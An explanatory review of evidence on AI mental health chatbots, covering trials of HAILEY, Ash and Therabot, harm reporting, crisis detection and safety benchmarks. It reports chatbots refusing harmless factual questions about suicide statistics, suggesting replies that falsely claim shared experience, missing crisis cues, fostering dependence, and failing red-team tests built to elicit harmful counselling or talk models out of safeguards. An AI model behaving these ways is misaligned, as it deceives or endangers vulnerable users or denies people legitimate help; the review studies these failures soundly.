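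The researchers randomly assigned 300 TalkLife users to write replies with HAILEY (139 people) or without it (161). Everyone had a short lesson on empathy and then answered ten old posts. Other TalkLife users compared the replies. They preferred those written with HAILEY 47% of the time and those written without it 37% of the time, and rated the rest equal. A program that scores empathy from 0 to 6 gave replies written with HAILEY an average of 1.77 and the others an average of 1.48. The paper's headline figure, a 19.6% increase in empathy, comes from these averages, which differ by only 0.29 points.

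The unaided volunteers' replies also scored higher than the original TalkLife replies to the same posts (1.48 versus 1.11), a bigger difference than HAILEY made. Some of that difference probably arose because unusually caring people signed up for the study, but a few minutes of training may help as much as the software, and a platform could offer both.

Sharma and colleagues found that HAILEY raised the empathy score by 39% among people who said they had trouble writing replies. This is plausible, but the researchers asked about trouble only after the task, when using HAILEY could already have affected people's answers. The subgroups are therefore less comparable than the original random groups.

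The researchers ran the experiment away from the live platform, so none of these replies went to a person in distress. They also removed posts about suicide and self-harm. The experiment therefore shows that volunteers can write more empathic messages with AI, but not that the messages help anyone. Some volunteers also complained that HAILEY's suggestions were often worded as if they had been through the same problem as the person who posted. A volunteer who accepted such a suggestion without thinking would give that person a false account of the volunteer's own experience.

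In 2022–23, Koko, another peer support service, used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, to draft replies to people who were actually asking for help. Its human supporters could edit or send the drafts. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, reported that recipients rated these messages higher than messages people wrote alone. Critics objected that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without proper informed consent. Morris said users had known about the feature. Koko soon withdrew it, and Morris explained that the messages lost their value once people learned a machine had helped write them, because simulated empathy felt empty.

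If he is right, high ratings for the wording are a poor guide to whether such a service will work, because part of the comfort in a message from a stranger is that the stranger took the trouble to write it. The TalkLife raters judged only the words, so their ratings could not measure that comfort.

### Working alone

People use Ash, Slingshot AI's generative therapy chatbot, without a clinician or volunteer in between. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 American adults who had at least moderate depression or anxiety when they started using Ash. Their average depression score (PHQ-9) fell from 15.5 to 10.8 after six weeks and 10.2 after ten, and their average anxiety score (GAD-7) fell from 13.1 to 9.4 over the ten weeks. Users also reported less loneliness and more time with other people, which is some reassurance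 for those who fear that chatbots replace human company.

The 5.3-point fall on the PHQ-9 is large, but the study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the fall Ash caused. Everyone joined when their scores were high, so natural recovery probably accounts for part of it. Other treatment may also have contributed, since 36% were taking psychiatric medication and 24% were in psychotherapy. Hull and colleagues argue that the improvement exceeds what other studies have found with placebos or no treatment, but the people in those studies may have differed from Ash's users in many ways.

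The number of people who answered the questionnaires also fell, from 305 at the start to 218 at six weeks and 160 at ten. People who feel better may be more willing to keep answering questions about an app. Suppose, for illustration, that the 145 people missing at ten weeks had started with average scores and had not improved at all. The average for the whole group would then be

(160 × 10.2 + 145 × 15.5) ÷ 305 ≈ 12.7

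which is a fall of 2.8 points, about half the reported one. In the Limbic Care trial, depression scores fell by almost as much in the workbook group. The true figure for Ash probably lies somewhere between 2.8 and 5.3, although it could be lower if some of the missing people got worse.

Even the 305 were a selected group, because people had to complete at least one follow-up questionnaire to be included. This excluded anyone who tried Ash, disliked it and never came back. Hull and colleagues checked whether missing answers affected the results and found no significant differences, but such checks can use only what people reported before they stopped responding.

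The low rate of harm is also uncertain because 87 people did not answer at six weeks. Of the 218 who did, only 5 (2.3%) had become clearly more depressed, which the researchers contrast with a rate of 12% on waiting lists. If a quarter of the missing people had also got worse, the overall rate would be about 9%.

The researchers grouped users by how their symptoms and social lives changed over time, and classed 48% as non-responders. This may be the study's most informative result. Two of the four authors work for Slingshot, a third holds shares in it, and the fourth has received funding from it, so they deserve some credit for reporting the result prominently.

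In a survey of students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, some said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. A conversation at the right moment may well have kept somebody safe. But suicidal thoughts often come and go, and a person cannot know what would have happened without the chatbot. A survey of users also misses people who quit Replika because it made them feel worse, and people who died. The survey therefore cannot show how many lives Replika saves or whether it saves more than it endangers, but it is a good reason to run a controlled study.

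### Who checks the output

| Chatbot | What reaches the person without a human check | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| Limbic Access | Its questions and encouraging remarks | A clinician assesses the patient before treatment |
| HAILEY | Nothing | A volunteer accepts, edits or ignores each suggestion |
| Limbic Care in group therapy | Its replies | A clinician sets the exercises and runs the sessions |
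| Ash | Its replies | Clinicians reviewed flagged sessions for the study |

With Limbic Access, the clinician's check adds almost no work, because the clinician would assess the patient anyway. This check is the main reason NICE considers the chatbot low risk. But it depends on the clinician judging independently, and experts told the committee that the software might present information selectively and steer clinicians towards a wrong diagnosis. NICE wants studies that compare the problems identified at assessment with those found by a gold-standard assessment.

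Volunteers using HAILEY flagged 2.9% of its suggestions (about 56 of 1,939) as inappropriate or unsafe. Most were merely irrelevant, but one contained a term related to self-harm. The volunteers did not seem to rely on the program too heavily, since fewer than 3% consulted it for every post and used what it offered. But they spent only about 20 minutes on the task, and a volunteer who has seen hundreds of good suggestions may stop reading them carefully.

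Ash relies on software instead. One program scans for messages that could be harmful or off-topic, and a language model then decides whether to block and replace them. In a test with ten difficult scenarios, 12% of Ash's unfiltered replies failed to meet clinical standards, a rate that Hull and colleagues describe as within the range for human therapists. They also checked 1,200 randomly chosen sessions and found no crisis that the software had missed. By the rule of three, up to 0.25% of the study's 7,493 sessions, or about 19, could still have contained a missed crisis. The later audit of 20,000 conversations did find missed cases.

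Having a person check every reply before it is sent would be expensive. Ash's 305 users exchanged about 193,000 messages with it, and spending ten seconds reading each one would take more than 500 hours. Checking would also delay replies, and people value chatbots partly because they answer immediately in the middle of the night. The expense and delay make it tempting to remove humans altogether, as when the chatbot Tessa replaced an eating disorder helpline.

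It is much harder to estimate what a human check prevents, because none of these studies ran the same chatbot with and without one. The Therabot trial gives a rough idea. Staff corrected 13 inappropriate replies to 106 people, who sent about 27,600 messages in total, or about one correction for every 2,100 messages. At that rate, a million similar users would receive more than 120,000 replies in need of correction.

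## How well do trials detect harm?

Most chatbot trials could easily have missed harm, and more than half did not report looking for it. Of the 39 randomised trials that Sohn and colleagues reviewed, 23 reported no systematic safety monitoring and no data on adverse events. Monitoring was less common in studies of generative chatbots, even though nobody can check these chatbots' replies in advance. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found formal monitoring of adverse events in only two. None of the 21 defined an adverse event. Many were early prototype or feasibility studies, which may explain part of the gap.

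Poor reporting of harm is common in other fields too. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* covers 23 completed trials of digital treatments, only six of which reported adverse events in their main results paper. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that published reports of psychiatric drug trials left out more than half of the deaths and suicides. When a paper mentions no harm, readers often cannot tell whether the researchers looked for it.

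### What good reporting contains

Researchers need to decide before a trial what they will count as harm. Under the international rules for clinical trials, an adverse event is serious if it leads to hospital admission, death, disability or a birth defect, is medically important in some other way, or would have had one of these results without preventive action. *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment* adds three harms that matter in mental health: worsening symptoms, new symptoms, and a lack of improvement. Lack of improvement counts as a harm because an ineffective treatment may keep someone from getting an effective one.

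The way researchers ask about harm also affects how much they find. In a systematic assessment, every participant gets the same questions or tests at set times. Researchers can instead wait for participants to report problems themselves, which can reveal harms nobody thought to ask about but will miss many others. Steenstra and colleagues cite estimates of adverse events in human therapy that range from 3% to over 50%, depending on the definitions and methods. If one chatbot trial reports an adverse event rate of 2% and another reports 20%, the first may have caused less harm, or its researchers may have asked fewer questions.

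Severity and duration matter because effective therapy can be unpleasant. One trial tested an online treatment for body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance. In the treatment group, 15 people (32%) had mild adverse events such as increased anxiety, compared with 6 (13%) of those who got supportive therapy. According to *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, these problems had passed within three months for all but four people. Two of the four were sleeping worse because exposure exercises had made them anxious. A simple count of events would make the treatment look more than twice as harmful as supportive therapy, without showing that most of the harm was brief.

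Judging what caused an adverse event is hard, especially when the people judging know which participants were given the chatbot. *Adverse Events Reporting in Digital Interventions Evaluations for Psychosis* collected 593 reports of adverse events from 18 evaluations of digital treatments. The trial teams had linked only 29 (4.9%) to the treatment or trial procedures, and in 9.6% of reports it was unclear what had happened to the participant.

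A deterioration rate, the share of people whose symptoms get clearly worse, means little without a control group. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* pooled data on 3,805 people and found that 5.8% of those who took an online CBT course without a therapist got clearly worse, compared with 9.1% of people in the control groups. For mental health apps more generally, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials of mental health apps* (2024) found a deterioration rate of 6.7%, which did not differ significantly from the rate in control groups.

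An average improvement does not show how many people got worse. According to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, PHQ-9 scores in the Therabot trial fell over four weeks by 6.13 points with the chatbot (standard deviation 6.12) and 2.63 points on the waiting list (standard deviation 6.03). If individual changes followed a bell curve, about 3% of Therabot's users and 10% of the waiting list would have got worse by five points or more. These estimates are encouraging, but the changes may not follow a bell curve if a few people reacted very badly. Researchers can count how many people got worse because they have everyone's scores.

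Researchers also need to find out why people leave a trial. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a checklist for reporting randomised trials, includes the number of people lost from each group and the reasons. *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* describes two small trials of online depression treatment for young people in which dropouts could have hidden harm. In one, 3% of those who completed the treatment had got clearly worse, but the figure would be 12% if everyone missing had got worse too. In the other, nobody who finished had got worse in either group, but all four missing people came from the treatment group.

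Dropout figures are a poor substitute for asking about harm, because they miss anyone who was harmed but stayed in the study. *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment in Depression and Bipolar Disorder* found that only 15 of 77 studies reported adverse events, and that those 15 did so by giving the number of dropouts.

### Why Therabot's trial tested a supervised chatbot

Staff in the Therabot trial stepped in over 15 safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 chatbot replies, including some that gave medical advice, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. These numbers do not show that Therabot is more dangerous than chatbots with no recorded incidents, because most other teams did not read the conversations as closely.

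Staff reviewed Therabot's replies after they were sent, and contacted the participant if one was inappropriate. A participant could therefore have read bad medical advice before staff corrected it. When Therabot detected suicidal thoughts, it automatically offered a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line, according to Dartmouth.

The trial's results therefore apply to the chatbot, its safeguards and its staff together. If staff had not stepped in, one of the 15 safety concerns might have ended in a suicide attempt. That would have been a serious adverse event in one of 106 users, or nearly 1%. Nobody knows whether this would have happened, because the researchers rightly did not leave people in danger.

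A company that released Therabot to the public would probably have to cut back the human review. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest that software could flag risky conversations for people to read, but this would be a different safety system from the one in the trial and would need its own test.

We also cannot tell from the 15 interventions whether Therabot made anyone suicidal. In *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment and Mental Health*, a trial of a different app, 22.7% of app users and 24.4% of controls reported suicidal thoughts, so such thoughts can be common with or without an app. Even this comparison is unreliable, because the researchers had these data for only 40% of the app group and 59% of the controls. People on Therabot's waiting list had no chatbot, so staff had no messages from them to read. A fair comparison requires asking both groups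 the same questions at the same times.

### Harms too rare for a trial to show

Even perfect monitoring cannot find a harm that happens to strike nobody in the trial. If each user has the same risk p, the chance that a group of n people contains no case is

chance of no case = (1 − p)^n

The trial for body dysmorphic disorder had 47 people in its treatment group and reported no serious adverse events. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with serious events in up to about 6% of patients. Junqueira and colleagues advise researchers not to call a treatment "safe", partly because readers may think the word means the treatment causes no harm.

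Therabot's group of 106 was larger, but still small for detecting harm. The table shows how likely a group of that size is to miss harms of various frequencies, and how many people the same rates would affect among 15 million users. Steenstra and colleagues estimate that 13 to 17 million American adults use general-purpose language models for their mental health.

| True rate of harm | Chance of no case among 106 people | People harmed among 15 million |
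|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 34% | 150,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1,500 |

These rates illustrate how a harm could affect thousands of people without appearing in any trial. They are not estimates of how often chatbots do harm. The deaths that families attribute to chatbots in lawsuits could be examples, if the allegations are true.

A trial would need about 3,000 chatbot users to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects one in 1,000. But a single case would be weak evidence that the chatbot caused it, since suicide attempts and hospital admissions also happen to people who don't use chatbots. If an event happened to one in 1,000 people without a chatbot and two in 1,000 with one, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The anxiety trials that Sohn and colleagues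 pooled had 7,621 participants in total.

Audits of real conversations, like the one Stamatis and colleagues did for Ash, can find rarer failures than trials can, but they cover only what people type. If someone closes the app and harms themselves an hour later, the conversation may show no sign of it. To find such cases, a company would have to follow up with users or link its records to health data, which raises serious privacy problems.

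### Harms that build slowly

Some harms are common enough for a trial to detect, but only if researchers measure them and follow participants for long enough. Neither the PHQ-9 nor the GAD-7 measures loneliness, dependence on a chatbot or delays in seeing a doctor. Consulting a chatbot before every difficult conversation could make someone calmer and improve their anxiety score while leaving them less able to cope without it.

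The largest attempt to measure such effects in the research covered here is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of the person's choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

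People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and more prone to problematic use, and they socialised less. The researchers accounted for starting levels, so the result does not simply reflect lonely people talking more from the beginning. But they did not randomly assign how long people talked. Someone who went through a breakup in the second week might have become lonelier and also used ChatGPT more.

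The differences between randomly assigned groups are better evidence of cause, but they were small and inconsistent. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. For the same amount of daily use, people assigned either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. However, the expressive voice led people to use the chatbot for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. If a voice does harm by keeping people talking, comparing people with equal use hides that harm. The advantages of voice also faded among heavy users.

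Fang and colleagues' four-week trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare ways of using ChatGPT but cannot show whether using it makes people lonelier than not using it. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all participants, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The trial was also a mild test of dependence. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot before. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so they could not detect any increase during that week. Four weeks may be too short for strong attachments to form, and people who already spend hours a day with a companion chatbot may react differently. The participants used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models.

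Delays in getting care are even harder to study when the control group is on a waiting list. If people put off seeing a therapist because they have a chatbot, a trial could detect this by counting how many people in each group start other treatment. But people on a waiting list may also put off seeing a therapist because they expect to get the chatbot soon, so the trial could find no difference between the groups. A better control group would be free to seek care as usual, with no promise of a chatbot later.

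Researchers can easily ask participants whether they have started other treatment. In the trial for body dysmorphic disorder, three people in the treatment group and two in the control group had started an additional treatment by the follow-up. In a study of the chatbot Ash by its makers, nearly half of the users had no clear benefit. It would help to know how many of them later found other help and how long they waited.

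### People the trials leave out

All these estimates apply only to the kinds of people who took part. Therabot's trial excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*. Five of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed excluded people with suicidal thoughts, and one of these also excluded anyone in therapy or on psychiatric medication. Addiction trials often have similar restrictions.

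Researchers have good reasons to exclude the most vulnerable people from trials. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe the exclusions as a way to limit these people's exposure to an unproven product. Random assignment is also hard to justify for someone in immediate danger, because it could put them on a waiting list for eight weeks when they need care at once.

The exclusions can make a chatbot look much less risky than it will be in ordinary use. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's eventual users are people whom its trial would have excluded. If the chatbot harms one in 50 of them and one in 1,000 of everyone else, the overall rate is

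0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.29%

That is about three times the rate a perfect trial would find, and the excluded people would suffer about 70% of the harm. A larger trial with the same exclusions would measure the lower rate more precisely but still miss the harm to excluded people. Screening at the start does not remove all the risk either, since some Therabot users still had suicidal thoughts.

Some digital trials do include people at high risk, such as the 18 evaluations in the psychosis review. Their reports linked the treatments to mood problems and worse psychosis in a few cases, which a trial that excluded people with psychosis could not have found. Developers of generative chatbots could admit higher-risk people to trials in stages, with clinicians ready to step in, and publish how often the clinicians had to intervene.

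## Do chatbots recognise a crisis and connect people to help?

Current chatbots usually recognise a plain statement of suicidal intent and respond to it safely. They are less reliable when the signs are indirect or spread over a long conversation. They also often recognise distress without directing the person to human help. Researchers know very little about whether people act on chatbots' referrals.

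### From a warning sign to human help

Escalation has five steps: the chatbot must detect a sign of danger, judge its urgency, reply, offer or make a connection to a human, and follow up. Signs of danger can be ambiguous. For example, a man who has been writing about his divorce might mention that he has found a new home for his dog and finally feels calm. Giving away something precious can mean that a person is preparing to die, but he may have rehomed the dog because he is moving into a flat.

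A program that searches for words like "suicide" will not react to this message. A language model may connect the dog with the divorce, or reply with tips on helping a dog settle in. In November 2025, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI using teenagers' accounts. The chatbots often overlooked clear signs of distress, offered physical explanations for them or followed a side topic, which Common Sense Media calls "missed breadcrumbs".

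Sometimes no single message is alarming, and the danger only becomes clear from the whole conversation. Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user who had a private code for suicidal thoughts. Ash's scanning program missed the code, but its language model, which had the user's earlier explanation, gave crisis resources.

The easiest way to judge urgency is to ask. VERA-MH, the test with 100 simulated users, gives its worst rating to a chatbot that doesn't clarify an ambiguous remark or that steers the person towards saying no, for example with "You're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?" But a chatbot can also ask too much, for example by repeating the same safety questions three times in a row to someone who mentions having been suicidal ten years ago.

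If a chatbot replies with only a hotline number, a person who has just disclosed something for the first time may feel dismissed and stop writing. A warm and attentive reply can also fail if it never mentions anyone else who could help, because the person may then keep talking only to the chatbot.

Long conversations make both failures more likely, if only because they contain more replies. If each reply has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 100 is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%. The errors are probably not independent, because a model generates each reply from the conversation so far, so an early mistake can lead to more.

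A chatbot can connect someone to a human by displaying a phone number, offering a button that starts the call, or bringing in a clinician who is already on duty. Spring Health, an American company that provides mental health care through employers and led the development of VERA-MH, can bring in a clinician at any hour for its own members. General assistants have no clinicians on call, so they send people to public helplines, which may be busy, closed or in the wrong country.

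Follow-up is the weakest step. A therapist who was worried about the man with the dog could phone him the next day, but a chatbot generally sends nothing until he writes again. If he opens a new conversation, the model may have no record of the last one. VERA-MH cannot test this because it treats every conversation as the first.

### Why most alarms are false

Few conversations involve anyone in danger, so even an accurate detector mostly raises false alarms. A detector's sensitivity is the share of people at risk that it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. Take a million conversations, 1,000 of them with someone at risk, and a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity:

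caught = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

missed = 1,000 − 950 = 50

false alarms = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

share of alarms that are real = 950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

A trained reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 900 hours to check all 10,940, and more than nine in ten would be false. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may start to skim. The detector would need a specificity of about 99.9% for half of its alarms to be real.

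A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose a slower, more thorough program rechecks every alarm, keeping 95% of the real ones and discarding 90% of the false ones. About 900 real and 1,000 false alarms remain, so nearly half are real, but the number of people missed doubles from 50 to about 100. Ash uses two checks: a fast one that flags anything possibly relevant, and a language model that confirms or rejects each flag.

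Slingshot's audit of Ash had the same problem on a small scale. A language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. In the September 2025 sample, clinicians reviewed every conversation that the model had flagged at least once and Ash's own detector had missed. Of these 276 conversations, 45 (16%) concerned suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The clinicians could not sustain this workload, so for December the team required three flags out of four. That left 68 conversations to review, and 35 of them (51%) were real cases.

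Ash's users also differ from the general public. Clinicians who read 600 randomly chosen conversations found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, or 1%, which is ten times the rate in the example above. The language model that screened the conversations had flagged all six, plus five others, so about half of its alarms were correct. With the same accuracy and only one person in 1,000 at risk, about 11% of its alarms would be correct. A detector that works well in a therapy app could therefore overwhelm the reviewers of a general assistant with false alarms.

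The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. An unnecessary helpline banner is a small annoyance, but a visit from the police can be frightening and sometimes dangerous. It makes sense to respond to every alarm with something simple and gentle, and to reserve human reviewers for the most serious ones. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team that reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others and that can refer imminent threats to the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

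### Questions about suicide

One way to test a chatbot is to send it a single message and examine the reply. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues published 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had graded by risk. Low-risk questions include how many Americans die by suicide each year. A well-calibrated model would answer these plainly and respond more carefully as the risk rises.

Stamatis and colleagues asked newer models the questions 100 times each. Another language model classified each reply as answering directly or turning to the person's safety and feelings instead.

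| Clinicians' rating of the risk | GPT-5.2 answered directly | Gemini 3 Flash | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 53% | 5% |
| Low | 92% | 65% | 27% |
| Medium | 66% | 13% | 18% |
| High | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Very high | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 answered almost none of the most dangerous questions but more than half of those in the next most dangerous category, where GPT-5.1 answered 79%. Ash avoided the dangerous questions and most of the harmless ones. A student who wants a statistic for an essay would rarely get it from Ash, which is tolerable in a therapy app but would be a serious fault in a general assistant. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash's low answer rates could reflect indiscriminate avoidance as well as good judgment.

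In the same paper, results depended heavily on the choice of test. Every model scored close to 100% on two other sets of prompts, one with blatantly unsafe requests and one with attempts to talk the model out of its safeguards. But on ten prompts about suicide and self-harm from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, 29% of GPT-5.2's replies were potentially harmful, as were 12% of GPT-5's and 0.4% of Ash's. Slingshot's researchers ran this comparison on the bare models, without the detectors and banners of the finished products, so ChatGPT's users may have seen fewer harmful replies than these figures suggest.

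Earlier single-message tests are mainly of historical interest. In Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, researchers sent 180 high-risk messages to six 2025 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok 3. The models commonly urged people to seek help but less often named a specific place to find it. Jared Moore and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models could not safely replace therapists because they expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and gave inappropriate replies. In the best-known example, recounted in Moen's *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (2026), a user who had just lost a job asked a factual question that hinted at a suicide plan, and GPT-4o answered it.

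Purpose-built products had problems too. Moen, whose company makes a wellness app, cites two tests. In one, none of 29 mental health chatbots met the full standard for responding to a crisis. In the other, a consumer health chatbot displayed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts.

### Simulated crises

Conversations with a simulated user test more of the escalation steps than single messages do. In most of these tests, models handle explicit danger better than hints of it, and are better at recognising distress than at referring people to help.

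Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the company Mpathic built its own benchmark and tested six models on 300 role plays about suicide. Fifty licensed clinicians designed the role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long. The models handled explicit risk better than less clear cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest overall. GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harmful replies, but the clinicians found that it was not always proactive enough, according to GeekWire.

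The gap between recognising distress and referring people to help is clearest in a study by the data company Scale AI, reported in October in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026). Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google identified distress but gave no referral in about 35% of test conversations, according to *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026). The problem was worst in conversations with several turns, where the models tended to offer empathy instead. The figure comes from test conversations, not ordinary use, and some mildly distressed people may not need a hotline. But an empathetic reply without a referral is a harder fault to notice than a cold reply, because it may satisfy the user.

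The research organisation Transluce ran the most extensive independent test and published the results in August 2026. It tested 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026, simulating more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic provided anonymised information about how real users talk to their chatbots, which made the simulations more realistic. Transluce found that newer models respond much better to people in obvious crisis, but sometimes still struggle with creative writing and role play about suicide, where a user may be writing fiction or describing themselves.

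#### What VERA-MH measures

VERA-MH follows the escalation steps more closely than any other test. A language model grades each conversation on whether the chatbot detected possible risk, confirmed it, guided the person to human care, was supportive and kept to the limits of an AI. For each of these, it works through a series of mostly yes-or-no questions, beginning with the most serious faults, and stops at the first fault it finds, so a developer can see which mistake lowered the rating. Belli and colleagues estimate that testing one company's model costs about $220.

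The 2026 paper covers Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. It reports 20 percentages for each model instead of a single score, which is more informative but makes the models hard to rank. Spring Health's *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026) reported "meaningful differences" between major models in an earlier round.

Spring Health does use a single score for its own product, an assistant that prepares members for their first therapy session. Mathew's *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* reports that the assistant first scored 76 out of 100, already higher than the general-purpose chatbots, and later 82. Its main weakness was that it offered too little support between detecting the risk and handing the person to a clinician. The test helped the company find and fix this problem. But the comparison with general-purpose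 chatbots comes from a company that helped write the test, sells a competing product and could improve that product against the same criteria.

The language model that grades the conversations agreed with clinicians' ratings about as closely as the clinicians agreed with each other, which was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. According to *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), these results are for an earlier version of VERA-MH, and the clinicians worked for Spring Health.

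VERA-MH can measure missed suicide risk much better than false alarms, because only 10 of its 100 simulated users have no suicide risk. With the recommended two conversations per user, a false alarm could occur in only 20 conversations. A model that raised none in those 20 could still have a false alarm rate of about 14%, which would be far too high in ordinary use, where almost all users have no suicide risk.

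#### Trying to make a chatbot fail

In most of these tests, the simulated user behaves like a person in distress. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) instead used simulated clients designed to bring out harmful behaviour in a model acting as a counsellor. It tested for 28 kinds of harm, such as blaming clients, making them dependent or leading them to doubt their own judgment. If a conversation of up to ten turns produced no such harm, a program revised the simulated client's approach and tried again, up to five times.

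All eight models failed in 91% to 99.7% of cases. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and the much older GPT-3.5, but none of the largest current models. These figures do not measure harm in real use. On the first attempt, the failure rates were 53% to 87%. If a model failed 53% of the time and the attempts were independent, it would fail at least once in five attempts in 98% of cases, so repetition alone could account for much of the increase.

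A reply also didn't have to be very bad to count as a failure. One failed reply suggested that a client whose coworkers had left them out of meetings might consider other explanations. Some therapists would suggest the same, and clinicians disagreed more about cases like this one than about most others.

The most useful result for crisis support is that two models failed far more often in longer conversations. In tests by Lee and colleagues, limiting the conversation to a single exchange cut the failure rate from 98% to 16% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 92% to 15% for Llama 3.1. A model that passes a single-message test may therefore do much worse over ten turns. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in 86% of cases and still failed in 97%, which suggests that refusals do little good if the harm comes elsewhere in the conversation.

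### What the audit of Ash counted

The audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash is valuable because real conversations are messier than simulated ones, even though most of its authors work for the company that makes Ash. The result depends on how Stamatis and colleagues defined a miss. They counted one only if clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm and Ash had offered no crisis resource during that conversation, either in a reply from its language model or in a banner displayed by a separate detector.

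The language model that screened the conversations flagged 800 of them. Ash's detector had already caught 456, and clinicians reviewed the other 344. They confirmed 80 cases that the detector had missed. Ash's language model had given crisis resources in 77 of these, so the detector and the model both missed three.

Stamatis and colleagues report this as 3 in 800, or 0.38%. But the 800 include 264 conversations in which clinicians found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so there was nothing to miss. Without these, the rate is still low, at 3 in 536 or about 0.6%, though it would be higher if some of the 456 conversations that nobody reviewed were also false alarms. The detector alone missed at least 80 of the 536, or 15%. This is good evidence for having two systems that work independently.

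All three misses involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact another person but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash calmed a user who wanted to self-harm, and the user then wrote that the urge had gone away. This third reply may have helped more than some that counted as successes, because a conversation passed if a hotline number appeared anywhere in it, even if Ash gave the number late or clumsily.

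The audit's other limitation is that the screening model might have overlooked cases. To check this, clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing what the software had flagged. They found six real cases, all of which had received crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that misses occur in at most 0.5% of conversations. But only about 1% of conversations involved any danger, so a rate of 0.5% would mean missing half of the people at risk. Finding no misses in six cases is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 46% among those people. A much larger random sample would narrow this range. The conversations also came only from users who had agreed to share their data, and people with the most to hide may be less likely to agree.

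### What OpenAI has reported about ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) provides the best information on how often these situations arise in a general assistant. It estimates how many weekly users show signs of three problems and compares the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with an updated one.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Replies meeting OpenAI's standard in hard tests, before and after | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as rated by experts |
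|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

At the time, 0.15% of weekly users was about 1.2 million people. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so the same share would be at least 1.5 million.

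These estimates are rough for the same reason that most alarms are false. If a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity flagged 0.15% of users, two-thirds of the flags would be mistakes and the true share would be only about 0.05%. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers considerably, and it does not say how accurate its detector is. The suicide figure also misses some people, because it covers only explicit signs and leaves out people like the man who gave away his dog.

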